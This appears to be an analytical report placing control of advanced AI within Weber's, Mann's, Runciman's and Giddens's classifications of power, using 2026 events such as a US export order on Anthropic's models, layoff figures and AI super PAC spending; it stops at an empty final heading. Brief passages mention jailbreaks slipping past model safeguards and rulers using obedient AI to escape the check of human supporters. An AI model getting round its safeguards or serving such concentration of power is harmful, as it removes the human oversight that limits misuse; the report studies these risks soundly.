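# Where control of advanced AI fits in Weber's, Runciman's and Giddens's classifications of power

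## What does it mean to classify control of AI as a kind of power?

Social power is the capacity of some people to get their way among others. Sociologists have long sorted it into kinds, and most lists include the power of the rich, of officials, of soldiers, and of people who shape belief, such as priests and newspaper owners. Theorists disagree about how many kinds there are and what makes something a separate kind. Advanced artificial intelligence here means the large general-purpose models that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. A few firms and governments decide who may use these models and how the models behave. This control might be a new kind of power, or it might be the power of wealth and office in a new setting. The answer depends on both the facts about AI and what a theorist means by a kind of power.

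### Power, its sources and the groups around it

Most later writers start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who described power in *Class, Status, Party* as the chance that one or more people can realize their own will in something people do together, even if others taking part resist. Weber (1922) repeated the idea in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* and added that it doesn't matter what the chance rests on.

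"Chance" here means probability, so power comes in degrees. Anter points out in *Power and Rulership in Max Weber* that, for Weber, power exists only in what people do toward one another, so nobody can own it the way they own a house. The resistance also doesn't have to happen. A father whose children never argue with him still has power over them if he would win an argument.

Weber's definition of power is very wide because it leaves open what power rests on. He thought any personal quality or combination of circumstances might put someone in a position to impose their will. His examples of superiority that gives influence include a bank's monopoly, skill in sport and erotic attractiveness. He called the concept "amorphous" and, as Anter notes, never worked out a typology of power, though he did for rule by command. Control of AI therefore counts as power in Weber's sense if it improves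 anyone's chance of getting their way. The definition doesn't help answer the harder question of whether an AI company's power differs in kind from a bank's.

A source of power is distinct from the person who holds it and the group that forms around it. In a farming society, land is a source of power (some theorists prefer "resource") because owning it gives the landowner an advantage over everyone who needs food. The landowner is the holder. The landed gentry, who intermarry and vote the same way, are a group that has formed among the holders, and the tenants may form a group of their own. But land can exist without a gentry. Weber insisted that a class is not in itself a community, only a possible basis for people to act together.

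The best-known classifications of power do not all classify the same thing. Weber called classes, status groups and parties "phenomena of the distribution of power", so they describe how power is distributed among people, not what it consists of. The sociologist Michael Mann lists sources of power. *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, a summary of Mann's theory by Domhoff, an American scholar of elites, describes classes as a product of economic organization. So "the owners of AI are a class" and "AI is a source of power" are different kinds of claim, and both could be true.

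One kind of power can also turn into another. Domhoff compares Mann's view to the physicist's idea of energy, in that economic power can become political power, religious power can raise armies, and no form is more basic than the others. Weber similarly wrote that social honor has often been the basis of political or economic power. The fact that one power can be converted into another is therefore weak evidence about what kind of power it is. An AI company that spends its profits on lobbying is doing what railroads and oil companies did, and its lobbying is not evidence for or against AI itself being a separate source of power.

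### Four theorists

Weber (1864–1920) left his largest work, *Economy and Society*, unfinished, and it came out after his death. In it he distinguished classes, status groups and parties. Members of a class share a position in the market. Members of a status group share a degree of social honor and usually a way of life. By a party, Weber meant any association that seeks influence over joint action, even inside a club.

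W. G. Runciman (1934–2020), a British sociologist, published *A Treatise on Social Theory* in three volumes between 1983 and 1997. He divided power into three kinds, according to whether people control the means of production, persuasion or coercion.

Anthony Giddens (born 1938), also British, set out his mature theory in *The Constitution of Society* (1984). He distinguished allocative resources, which are command over material things, from authoritative resources, which are command over people's activities.

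In *The Sources of Social Power* (four volumes, 1986–2013), the sociologist Michael Mann distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political sources of power. Each is an organizational means of reaching goals, whatever those goals are.

None of these theorists devised his scheme with AI models in mind, and very little published work has since applied the schemes to them. This report therefore infers where AI belongs in each scheme from the theorist's definitions, except where it names an author who has argued for the placement.

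### Three things a person can control

The phrase "control of AI" covers three different things. The first is ownership of the physical and digital assets: the specialized chips that run a model, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers that training produces and that define the model. The second is the right to decide who uses the model and for what. The third is the ability to shape how the model behaves, through training and the safeguards around it. A single firm could have all three, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did not.

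Anthropic owned its models' weights but rented many of its chips from a competitor, Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In a stock-market filing that Willison (2026) quotes, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX was training a rival model, Grok 5, at Colossus II. The companies have since enlarged the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, with agreements running to 2029, according to *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (TMTPost, 2026), a Chinese news item on Anthropic's own filing. After an initial period either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could eventually take the capacity back. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) describes the capacity as support for Claude in general, so the example concerns Anthropic's models as a family rather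 than any one model.

On June 12, 2026, the US government took over the decision about who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The order was an export control, a rule that restricts what foreigners may receive. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5, according to Albergotti and Smith's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The government lifted the controls altogether on June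 30, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same day. This is close to a textbook case of power in Weber's sense.

In July 2026, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relayed a CNBC report that the administration was dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Weber held that law improves a person's chance of holding power but does not always secure it, so in a dispute like this, a company may have the formal right to choose its users while an official effectively makes the choice.

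Throughout, Anthropic still wrote the safeguards that govern what Fable 5 will and will not do. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers helped by trying to break them before the launch. Anthropic's control was also incomplete. The government was apparently alarmed by a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests so that a model slips past its safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that it suspected no developer could yet prevent jailbreaks completely. The ability to shape a model's behavior is therefore a matter of degree, which is consistent with Weber's description of power in terms of chances, and a user who finds a jailbreak takes a little of that ability from the developer.

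### Four possible answers

How distinct is control of AI from the powers that sociologists already recognize? There are four answers to compare.

1. It is a new source of power, beside the known ones. People who have it can get their way because they have it, and a full account of their wealth, office, arms and influence over opinion would leave something out.
2. It is a new form of a known source. Slavery and wage labor are both forms of economic power, though they work very differently, and control of AI might be a further form of economic power or of some other kind.
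3. It is a means that strengthens several known sources at once, without being a source itself.
4. It is an ordinary case of a known source. Owning a data center is then like owning a steel mill.

None of the four theorists used this scale, which was devised for this comparison. It measures difference in kind, not size. Oil made some families and states extremely powerful, but it is still an ordinary case on this scale because most theorists would classify it as economic power. The answer may also depend on what someone controls. Someone could reasonably regard chips as ordinary property and still be unsure how to classify the ability to decide how a model treats millions of users.

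The third answer has to distinguish a means, in the intended sense, from money, which also seems to strengthen every kind of power. A rich man can hire soldiers and buy a newspaper, but he has to give up money to get them. A means in the intended sense makes soldiers more effective and a newspaper more persuasive for people who already have them.

The printing press can be classified in all four ways. A printer in Venice around 1500 owned equipment, hired workers and sold books for profit, so the shop on its own is an ordinary case of economic power. The press also strengthened several kinds of power at once, since bishops used it to print indulgences, kings to print proclamations, reformers to print pamphlets and, somewhat later, officers to print drill manuals. Someone who considers the daily newspaper, which reached strangers every morning, may prefer to call the press a new form of ideological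 power. Writers who called the press a "fourth estate", alongside clergy, nobility and commons, came near to treating it as a new source of power. All of them could have agreed on the facts about printing and still disagreed about whether to classify the asset, its uses or the organizations that grew up around it.

Weber held that a classification "can only be judged by its results", and that clear concepts matter most where real cases shade into one another. Classifying control of AI is therefore more than a quarrel over labels if it helps explain the limits on power.

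### What hangs on the answer

Modern societies check different kinds of power in different ways. Competition law, taxes and trade unions limit the power of wealth. Elections, courts and fixed terms limit officeholders. Civilian command limits armies, as does, in the last resort, soldiers' refusal to fire. Rival newspapers, churches and parties limit anyone's hold on opinion. A judge will not classify an AI company's power in sociological terms before applying any of these checks, but whether they work will depend on what that power rests on.

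If control of AI is an ordinary case of economic power, an authority that could break up an oil company can break up an AI company, provided it acts fast enough and has the political will. If it is a new form of an existing power, the checks on older forms are a good starting point but need reworking, much as the arrival of factories required factory laws. If it is a means of strengthening several powers at once, each check would still apply to the power it was designed for, but the checks together assume that different people mostly hold those powers. That assumption could fail if the same system helped one owner to sell, persuade, police and fight. A new source of power would be the worst case for existing institutions, because its holder could get their way while obeying competition law, losing no lawsuits, holding no office and commanding no troops.

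The events of June 2026 offer some evidence that old instruments for checking power can work on AI. An export control order took two of the most capable models in the world off the market within hours. It was also blunt, because an order about foreigners shut out Americans too. Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that this order had not come through a transparent process set down in statute. The check also worked by adding to the power of an office, which then needs to be checked itself. Because the case concerns only access, and a company that complied at once, it tells us little about how well export control would work against an unwilling company, or on the ability to shape a model's behavior.

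Some checks on rulers depend on people's ability to refuse orders rather than on law. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that even dictators currently rely on supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those supporters can desert. If AI systems aligned with the ruler's commands could do the work of soldiers and officials, the ruler would no longer need those supporters. This is a forecast about systems nobody has built yet, and it may overestimate how far machines can replace a loyal staff. But such a ruler would not have to break any law to escape the check.

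## How does Mann decide what is a source of power, and where does AI fall?

Michael Mann counts four sources of power because he thinks people have found four especially effective ways of organizing one another. He explains why each one counts, so we can ask whether control of AI should count too. In the third volume of *The Sources of Social Power* (2012), he defines power as the capacity to get others to do things they would otherwise not do. This is close to Weber's definition but omits Weber's mention of resistance.

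### The four sources

Mann traces ideological power to people's need to find ultimate meaning in life, share norms and values, and take part in art and ritual with others. Churches are the classic example, but he also counts nationalism, socialism and environmentalism. People can't be certain about the world, so they fill the gaps in their knowledge with beliefs that nobody can test scientifically, and they are most open to new ones in a crisis. Mann calls an ideology transcendent if it cuts across existing institutions and recruits from all of them, as a new religion does, and immanent if it raises the morale of an existing group.

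Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume the produce of nature. Mann thinks it reaches into daily life more routinely than the other three sources of power, since most people work for about a third of every day. Its main modern organization is industrial capitalism, in which a few people own most of the resources and most other people sell their labor.

Domhoff, summarizing Mann's first volume (1986), describes military power as organized physical violence. States command most armies today, but guerrillas have military power too, and so did conquering armies that answered to no state. Mann therefore separates military from political power, a choice that other sociologists dispute.

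Mann uses "political power" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean only the power of states. States have this power because it is useful for one center to make rules and settle disputes for a whole territory. Ralph Schroeder, an Oxford sociologist who has edited two books about Mann, explains in the introduction to *An Anatomy of Power* (2006) that Mann distinguishes despotic power, which a state has over society, from infrastructural power, which it exercises through society. An absolute monarch had the despotic power to have a courtier beheaded, but had so little infrastructural power that he could hardly find out what a village produced. A modern democracy has little despotic power but enough infrastructural power to take tax out of every paycheck.

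### Three pairs of terms

Mann also describes how people exercise power, with three pairs of terms that apply to all four sources.

*Distributive* power is power that some people have over others, and *collective* power is what people gain by cooperating. Workers and employers fight over wages, but they also need each other to make anything. Mann says a huge growth in collective power let the world's population rise from 1.6 billion in 1900 to almost 7 billion in 2010.

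*Authoritative* power works by command and conscious obedience, as when an officer orders a platoon forward. (Giddens's "authoritative resources" are a different idea.) *Diffused* power spreads without anyone giving orders. For example, when the price of bread rises, people buy less, and the constraint may seem natural to them.

*Extensive* power organizes large numbers of people over great distances, as a world trading network does. *Intensive* power draws a high level of commitment from those involved, as in the fascist paramilitaries that fought in the streets of Europe between the world wars.

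Control of a widely used AI model seems to fit both halves of each of Mann's pairs. When a company retrains its chatbot to refuse certain requests, managers exercise authoritative power by ordering engineers to make the change, but users' options change without anyone commanding them. The same chatbot can reach people on every continent and keep a single user in conversation for hours. It helps users do things they could not do alone, and it gives the company some power over them.

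This mixture makes control of AI potentially very effective, because Mann thinks power is greatest when it combines all these forms. But the mixture does not make control of AI a new kind of power, because economic power, he writes, already normally combines authoritative with diffused power and extensive with intensive power. A supermarket chain, for example, gives orders to its staff and constrains its shoppers through prices.

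### What earns a place on the list

In his first volume, Mann wrote that the four sources matter most because of "the particular organizational means each possesses to attain human goals", not because of how strongly people desire what each one offers. Needs may draw people into a network, but they get power from it only as far as its organization reaches. Domhoff notes that until quite recently an army could carry only enough food to march 50 or 60 miles before it had to live off the land, so supply limited a general's power however fierce the soldiers were. Schroeder finds the same reasoning in Mann's view that the ideas of the French Revolution had a limited effect abroad partly because no organization could carry them very far.

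A source also needs some independence. In *Response to the critics* (2016), Mann writes that each source generates its own networks and has its own "logic of development", so none of them reduces to another. In *Power, States, and Wars* (2022), an interview with Adereth, he illustrates such a logic with capitalism's tendency toward monopoly and with creative destruction, in which new industries wipe out old ones.

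The independence is only relative, though. According to Domhoff, the state controlled farming and trade through most of Chinese history, yet Mann still treats economic power as a source. The state itself draws on all three of the other sources, because it raises money, commands soldiers and sponsors schools. In *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), Mann argued that the state's independence comes mainly from a form of organization centralized over a territory, which only a state can provide.

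Although Mann did not set these remarks out as a checklist, together they imply that control of AI would be a fifth source of power if it organized people in a way the existing four do not, and if that organization developed by its own logic. Having to obey a government would not disqualify it, just as it did not disqualify Chinese merchants.

### Whose organization does AI work through?

The firms that make the leading AI models raise capital, hire staff, buy or rent chips and charge customers. When Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX, for example, the two companies have an ordinary market relationship, though the sums are unusually large. These activities are all forms of economic organization.

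Once models are in use, they contribute to more varied kinds of power, depending on who uses them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes an automated system at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions that flagged around 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. The flags mattered to claimants because the department pays their benefits; the same software run by a hobbyist would have put nobody's income at risk. The system added to the state's infrastructural power, its ability to reach into people's lives and carry out its decisions there. By the same reasoning, a model that picks targets matters because an army will fire on them, and a model that ranks news stories matters because a platform already has an audience.

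The organizations that adopt such systems can also get rid of them. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool that had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", and the British government abandoned an algorithm it had used to grade students whose exams were canceled in 2020. But each of these systems did only one job. A general-purpose model that an organization uses for a hundred jobs would be much harder to remove, especially since, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, staff redesign their procedures around a system and become expert in using it. This dependence gives the model's supplier power. In Mann's terms that power is economic, like the power that suppliers of oil and electricity have had for a century.

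Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues go much further, arguing that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises. In their view, an entity is an actor when others have to arrange their behavior around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. This definition seems too broad. A traffic light arguably meets it, but the power at a crossroads belongs to the city that installed the light.

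Even if they are right, they have added a new holder of power, not a new source. Their fourth actor works through economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. They cite Mann among others for this list, which looks much like his four sources with ideology split in two. They also say that AI's legitimacy comes entirely from the people and institutions that design the systems and rely on them. On Mann's test, that counts against treating AI as a fifth source.

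### Does AI meet a need that the other four do not?

*Power and Leadership* (2018), a mathematical treatment of Mann's theory, argues that his four types of power are universal because each corresponds to a basic motive. People go along with political power because they see a benefit in belonging to the group, with military power to avoid harm, with economic power to receive something, and with ideological power because their values have changed. If the paper is right, Mann's scheme may be complete, since a fifth source would require a fifth motive and AI does not obviously supply one. For example, a driver follows a navigation app to get home sooner, and an employee uses the company's model because the company pays the wages.

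Mann emphasizes organization over desire, so he would probably not accept motives as the foundation of the scheme. But he does link ideological and economic power to human needs, so it is reasonable to look for a need that AI meets and the four sources do not. Two possible needs are hard to place among the four sources.

Mann's 1986 version of ideological power included the social organization of knowledge as well as meaning, according to *Sources of power*, a University of Sussex teaching summary. By 2012 he was tying ideology to beliefs that nobody can test. This later definition leaves no clear place for a chatbot that explains a blood test or a tax form, unless the chatbot counts as an ordinary commercial service.

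The other is companionship, which some lonely people seek from chatbots. It is distinct from ultimate meaning, material goods, defense and regulation. Families and friends have always provided it, but Mann does not list them as a separate source of power, presumably because no family organizes millions of people. A firm whose chatbot befriended millions would provide companionship on a scale no family could. For now such a firm has customers, as other firms do, and if it used the friendships to spread opinions, it would be exercising ideological power. Companionship is probably the use of AI that fits Mann's list least well.

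### Mann's answer about science

Mann has already considered whether science, a candidate similar to AI, is a source of power. Schroeder had argued that science, driven by technology, is one of three autonomous structures in modern societies, alongside market capitalism and the state. Mann agreed that science is not an ideology, since other researchers can replicate or refute its findings, and that it has enormously increased what people can do together. He admitted that science "complicates my model" but still would not call it a source of power. He wrote that scientists rarely try to command obedience, and that science has very little distributive power because it serves people who already have another kind of power. His example was nuclear power, which scientists invented but economic, political and military leaders control.

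Schroeder's introduction to *Global Powers* (2016) repeats the complaint that Mann should have treated science and technology as a separate source. In the same book, Heiskala's *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions* (2016) proposes six sources, adding natural and artefactual power to Mann's four and renaming ideological power "cultural". An AI model is an artefact, so it would presumably fall under Heiskala's artefactual power, and it seems to fit Schroeder's category of science and technology very well. Both were writing before chatbots came into wide use. Schroeder later turned to AI for a different purpose. *AI and Social Theory* (Mökander and Schroeder, 2024) proposes using AI models to test sociological theories by how well they predict events, and takes Randall Collins's theory of how states break down as its example.

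Mann's reply about science applies to AI only in part. It works well for collective power, and industrialization supports it further. In Schroeder's reading of Mann, industry and capitalism together increased collective power so much that they transformed the other sources, above all the infrastructural power of the state. But nation-states adapted industry to their own ends, and Mann did not add it to his list of sources. If industry was not a fifth source, then even if AI changes everything, that is not enough to make it one.

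The reply works less well for distributive power. The physicists who built the atomic bomb handed it to a government. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models and lets others use them on terms it can change, which gives it a power over its customers that the physicists never had over anyone. But landlords and patent holders have the same sort of economic power.

### The case for a fifth source

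The best argument for a fifth source of power begins with Mann's emphasis on organization. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* groups AI with bureaucracies, markets and democracy, because each is a systematic way to reorganize relationships among people. In Mann's scheme, economic power depends heavily on markets and political power on officials. If AI is comparable to a market or a bureaucracy, it might support a source of power in the same way.

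Members of human organizations work together because they want their wages, believe in the cause or fear punishment. If a company replaced its clerks, salespeople and managers with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, the agents would need none of these motives. The company would then have a way of getting large, complicated things done that Mann's four sources do not describe. If the agents also designed their own successors, the organization might acquire its own logic of development. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" of this kind, in which machines keep improving themselves beyond human understanding.

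The history of early states supports this argument to some extent. According to Domhoff, the earliest states were closely allied with religious institutions and may have grown out of them, so an observer at the time could easily have mistaken political power for a branch of religion. Mann calls the general process interstitial emergence, in which people pursuing their goals build new networks in the gaps between established institutions. A fifth source of power would probably begin the same way, inside firms and government departments, and would be hard to recognize.

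There are two objections to treating AI as a new source of power. First, Mann expected new networks to appear mostly as rearrangements of the existing sources, as when capitalism rearranged economic power. Second, he defines power as getting other people to do things. A firm with a million perfectly obedient AI agents still has to persuade customers to pay and officials to leave it alone. For that it needs attractive goods, friendly laws, popular beliefs or, as a last resort, weapons, all of which belong to Mann's four sources. The second objection is convincing for the systems of 2026, but it would be weaker for a ruler with enough machines to need less from other people.

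Under Mann's test, control of AI in 2026 fits the third of the four possible answers, a means that strengthens several known sources of power at once. This is an inference from his definitions. Owning chips and weights is ordinary economic power. The right to decide who uses a model is economic when a company exercises it and political when a government does, as the US government did in June. The ability to shape how a model behaves is the reason not to call control of AI economic as a whole, since the same training can affect what a company sells, whom a benefits office investigates, where an army aims and what an audience believes. But in each case people respond to the company, the office, the army or the platform. The case for calling control of AI a fifth source would be much stronger if large numbers of people began to coordinate their lives through AI systems in a way that no firm,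 state, army or movement had organized.

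## Where do Weber's class, status and party put control of AI?

The three terms of Weber's *Class, Status, Party* name groups of people, whereas Mann listed sources of power. Applying the essay to AI therefore means looking for people whose prospects improve or worsen because someone controls AI, and people who band together to influence what happens to it.

### Class and the owners of AI

Weber spoke of a class only where three conditions hold. A number of people must share a specific cause of their life chances, meaning their typical prospects of getting goods, living in decent conditions and having certain experiences. That cause must be purely economic, either owning goods or having ways to earn. It must also work through a market, so Weber concluded that class situation is ultimately market situation. He treated slaves as a status group rather than a class in this technical sense, because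 their fate doesn't depend on anything they can offer for sale.

Weber's basic class division is between people with property and people without it. Owners bargain from a stronger position because they don't have to sell. A merchant can hold out for a better price, while a laborer with nothing else to offer has to take the going wage or go hungry. Weber then sorted owners by what they own, including houses, mines, cattle, slaves, money and "transferable monopolies of any kind".

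A model's weights fit that last item well. While a developer keeps them secret, nobody else can run the model without the developer's permission, and the developer could sell or license them to another firm. Chips are ordinary capital goods. Weber also separated rentiers, who live on returns from their property, from entrepreneurs, who use property to run a business. SpaceX is a rentier with respect to the chips it rents to Anthropic, and Anthropic is an entrepreneur. These placements are straightforward inferences from Weber's definitions.

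The owners' sales have grown very fast. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Anthropic also had an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, so some of its customers' money went straight to the owners of chips. Worldwide, companies' capital spending on AI will exceed $1 trillion in 2026, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Neither the sales nor the spending proves that the owners' advantage will last, since investors also once poured money into railroads, many of which went bankrupt.

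Class fully covers only one of the three parts of control, which is ownership. It covers the right to choose users when a company uses that right to earn money, for instance by charging some customers more. It covers the ability to shape a model's behavior only so far as this helps to sell the product. If a developer trained its chatbot to speak warmly of one political party and sales stayed the same, nobody's class situation would change.

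### When the property is a skill

Weber distinguished people without property by the services they can offer. A graphic designer's skill resembles property because it brings her an income that others can't get. Part of her pay is what the British sociologist John Scott (2007), in *Power, Domination and Stratification*, calls a skill-based rent, roughly the premium she can charge because few other people can do what she does. But her skill is less useful than property because it earns income only while she works, and she can't store unsold hours for a better year. If a model produces acceptable logos for a few cents, she can lose the premium even though she is as good at her job as before. Because only the market has changed, this is a change of class situation in Weber's strict sense.

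The owner of the model holds as property something that designers used to sell as a service. This is the best argument for calling AI a new form of class power, but it has precedents. Power looms did much the same to handloom weavers, and Weber's list of property already included slaves, whose masters owned a capacity for work that other employers had to hire. A general-purpose model differs from the loom mainly in how many trades it affects at once.

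It is hard to tell how far this has gone. Goldman's economists counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. As Lichtenberg points out, the count misses firms that stop hiring or let teams shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs that AI did not cause. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, notes that evidence of productivity gains from AI at work is still scarce, and a company might rather credit new technology than admit weak sales.

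The monthly figures are another reason for caution. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. AI models did not get worse over the summer, so the drop probably reflects, at least in part, which reasons employers chose to give. The firm's Andy Challenger suggested in April that even where AI isn't replacing jobs, it is taking the money for them. If so, a worker can lose out to the owners of AI without any model doing her work, because her employer cut staff to pay for computing. Weber's concept easily covers this case, just as it would if the employer had cut staff to pay for trucks.

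The labor market as a whole has held up. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest four-week average on record. Goldman's economists expect more displacement in later years, particularly in a recession, because the share of Americans in routine jobs fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects a milder effect and compares AI to the crane, which spares people from carrying the steel for skyscrapers they still build.

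So far the harm seems to consist largely of jobs that people never get. Unemployment is now higher among young tech workers than among tech workers overall. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Stanford study from August, which found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations about 19 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Among people who have lost a job, however, those aged 35 and over are hit hardest, according to Goldman research reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both findings are compatible with skills losing value, since beginners struggle to sell theirs and experienced workers have the largest premium to lose. But none of these figures shows the price of a skill. To show that AI has lowered that price, we would need to see pay falling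 for people who have the skill, compared with similar people whose work AI can't do.

Students seem to expect the price of programming to fall. In the fall of 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell by about 12 percent among undergraduates and 10.4 percent among graduate students, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). The center names no cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) lists affordability, limits on federal graduate loans, and AI among the pressures on enrollment generally. Part of the decline may also be a return to normal after a boom in which colleges greatly expanded their computer science departments, as MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) recounts. Even a clear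 move away from the subject would show only what students believe about their future chances.

Weber thought people in the same class situation might act together once they could see what caused it. Otherwise they may only grumble, or quietly work more slowly. A designer whose manager announces that AI will do her job can see the cause. A graduate who gets no reply to 200 applications can't tell whether to blame AI, interest rates or a bad résumé. If AI mostly reduces hiring, Weber's reasoning suggests that many people will be disappointed separately and few will join a workers' movement.

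Weber also observed that workers resent the manufacturer they bargain with more than the shareholders and bankers who receive much of the profit. By that logic, people should blame their own employers before they blame AI developers. American voters have not quite followed this pattern. In the November 2026 midterms, they rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. But data centers are the part of the AI industry that people live near, so the votes may have had more to do with neighborhoods and electricity bills than with jobs.

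### Status and the expert professions

Status rests on honor, the esteem a community gives to people who share some quality. Weber thought that property usually brings honor eventually, but that an old elite will fully accept only the descendants of a newly rich man, however well he copies its manners. Members of a status group mostly marry and socialize among themselves. They also practice closure, reserving goods and jobs for one another, at first by custom and later perhaps by law. The German word for a status group is *Stand*. A note to Weber's *The Distribution of Power*, a condensed teaching version of the essay, compares it to the French use of "estate", a group with hereditary ties and its own rights and responsibilities.

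Weber counted occupational groups as status groups too, because their members claim honor through the way of life that goes with the work. Doctors and lawyers, for example, enjoy esteem and hold licenses that keep other people out. AI might weaken the esteem without weakening the licensing, or the reverse.

Esteem for experts depends partly on their knowing things that other people don't. Scott argues that experts get others to follow their advice by successfully claiming a monopoly of technical knowledge in their field. A patient who has already discussed her scan with a chatbot may be less ready to defer to her doctor. The doctor would then have less authority over her, but her neighbors may think as highly of doctors as ever. Weber tied honor to style of life and social distance more than to usefulness. In his example, the sculptor had less standing than the painter because he worked in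 dust like a mason, while the painter had a studio like a salon. Similarly, lawyers who draft by hand might one day have more standing than lawyers who supervise a machine, or less, regardless of which group produces better contracts.

Closure holds up better against AI. A chatbot that can interpret a scan still can't sign a prescription where the law requires a licensed doctor. Programmers never had that protection, since anyone may write software for a living. In fall 2026, undergraduate enrollment in health majors at four-year colleges rose by 6.2 percent while computer science enrollment fell, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. This is consistent with closure protecting people from AI. But much health work is also physical, and an aging population needs more of it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of licensing from these other factors.

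Narayanan expects checking and supervision to take up more of people's working time as the core of each task shrinks. If he is right, a profession that loses its monopoly on doing the work could still keep the sole right to sign off on it.

Weber made the general claim that every technical upheaval threatens the status order and pushes class into the foreground, and that status hierarchies grow back when change slows down. If this holds for AI, experts' prospects will depend more on what the market pays them and less on their titles while the technology keeps changing quickly. There is little direct evidence either way yet, because layoff and enrollment figures don't measure how much esteem experts have.

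Status can also slow the adoption of AI. The political writer Richard Hanania, in an essay that Lichtenberg describes, listed eight reasons why a middle manager might keep employees even after AI can produce their reports. The first is to have people to boss around. Weber made a similar point when he wrote that status groups hinder the market from working strictly as a market. Another of Hanania's reasons is that loyal subordinates are useful in factional struggles, and a faction inside an office is a party in Weber's sense.

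### Party and the AI companies' money

For Weber, a party may pursue a cause or its own members' advantage, and it usually pursues both. A party needs a community with a staff that enforces the rules, because it tries to influence that staff and, if possible, fill it with its own followers. AI companies and their executives and investors tried both in 2025 and 2026, by lobbying current officials and spending money on elections to help choose the next ones.

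Much of the election money went through super PACs, American committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard, while a rival network, Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to such groups before the midterms. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent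 $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

The networks got little for their money. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026) calculated in late October, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and linked the retreat to public anger about data centers and jobs. The most the industry spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Elon Musk, whose company rents chips to Anthropic, also backed a losing candidate in Texas, according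 to Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*.

Lobbying attracts less attention and may work better. The American watchdog group POGO reviewed disclosures in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61 percent from a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic are still catching up with older companies. Google spent about $6.5 million in the first half of the year, more than the two combined, according to Financial Times figures cited by the Norwegian site digi.no in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*.

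Spending totals are a poor measure of influence, because a losing campaign may still frighten other candidates and the disclosures don't show whether a meeting changed an official's mind. None of this activity is unique to AI, and Campaign Legal Center describes the donors as closely following the cryptocurrency industry's methods. The power here comes from money, whereas a company that used its own models to win voters over would be using persuasion.

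Weber ridiculed the idea that individuals may be wrong about their interests but a class never is, and the quarrel between the two networks also supports his view. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI are in much the same class situation, yet they financed opposing sides, which shows that a party can recruit from a class without representing it.

### Scott's objection

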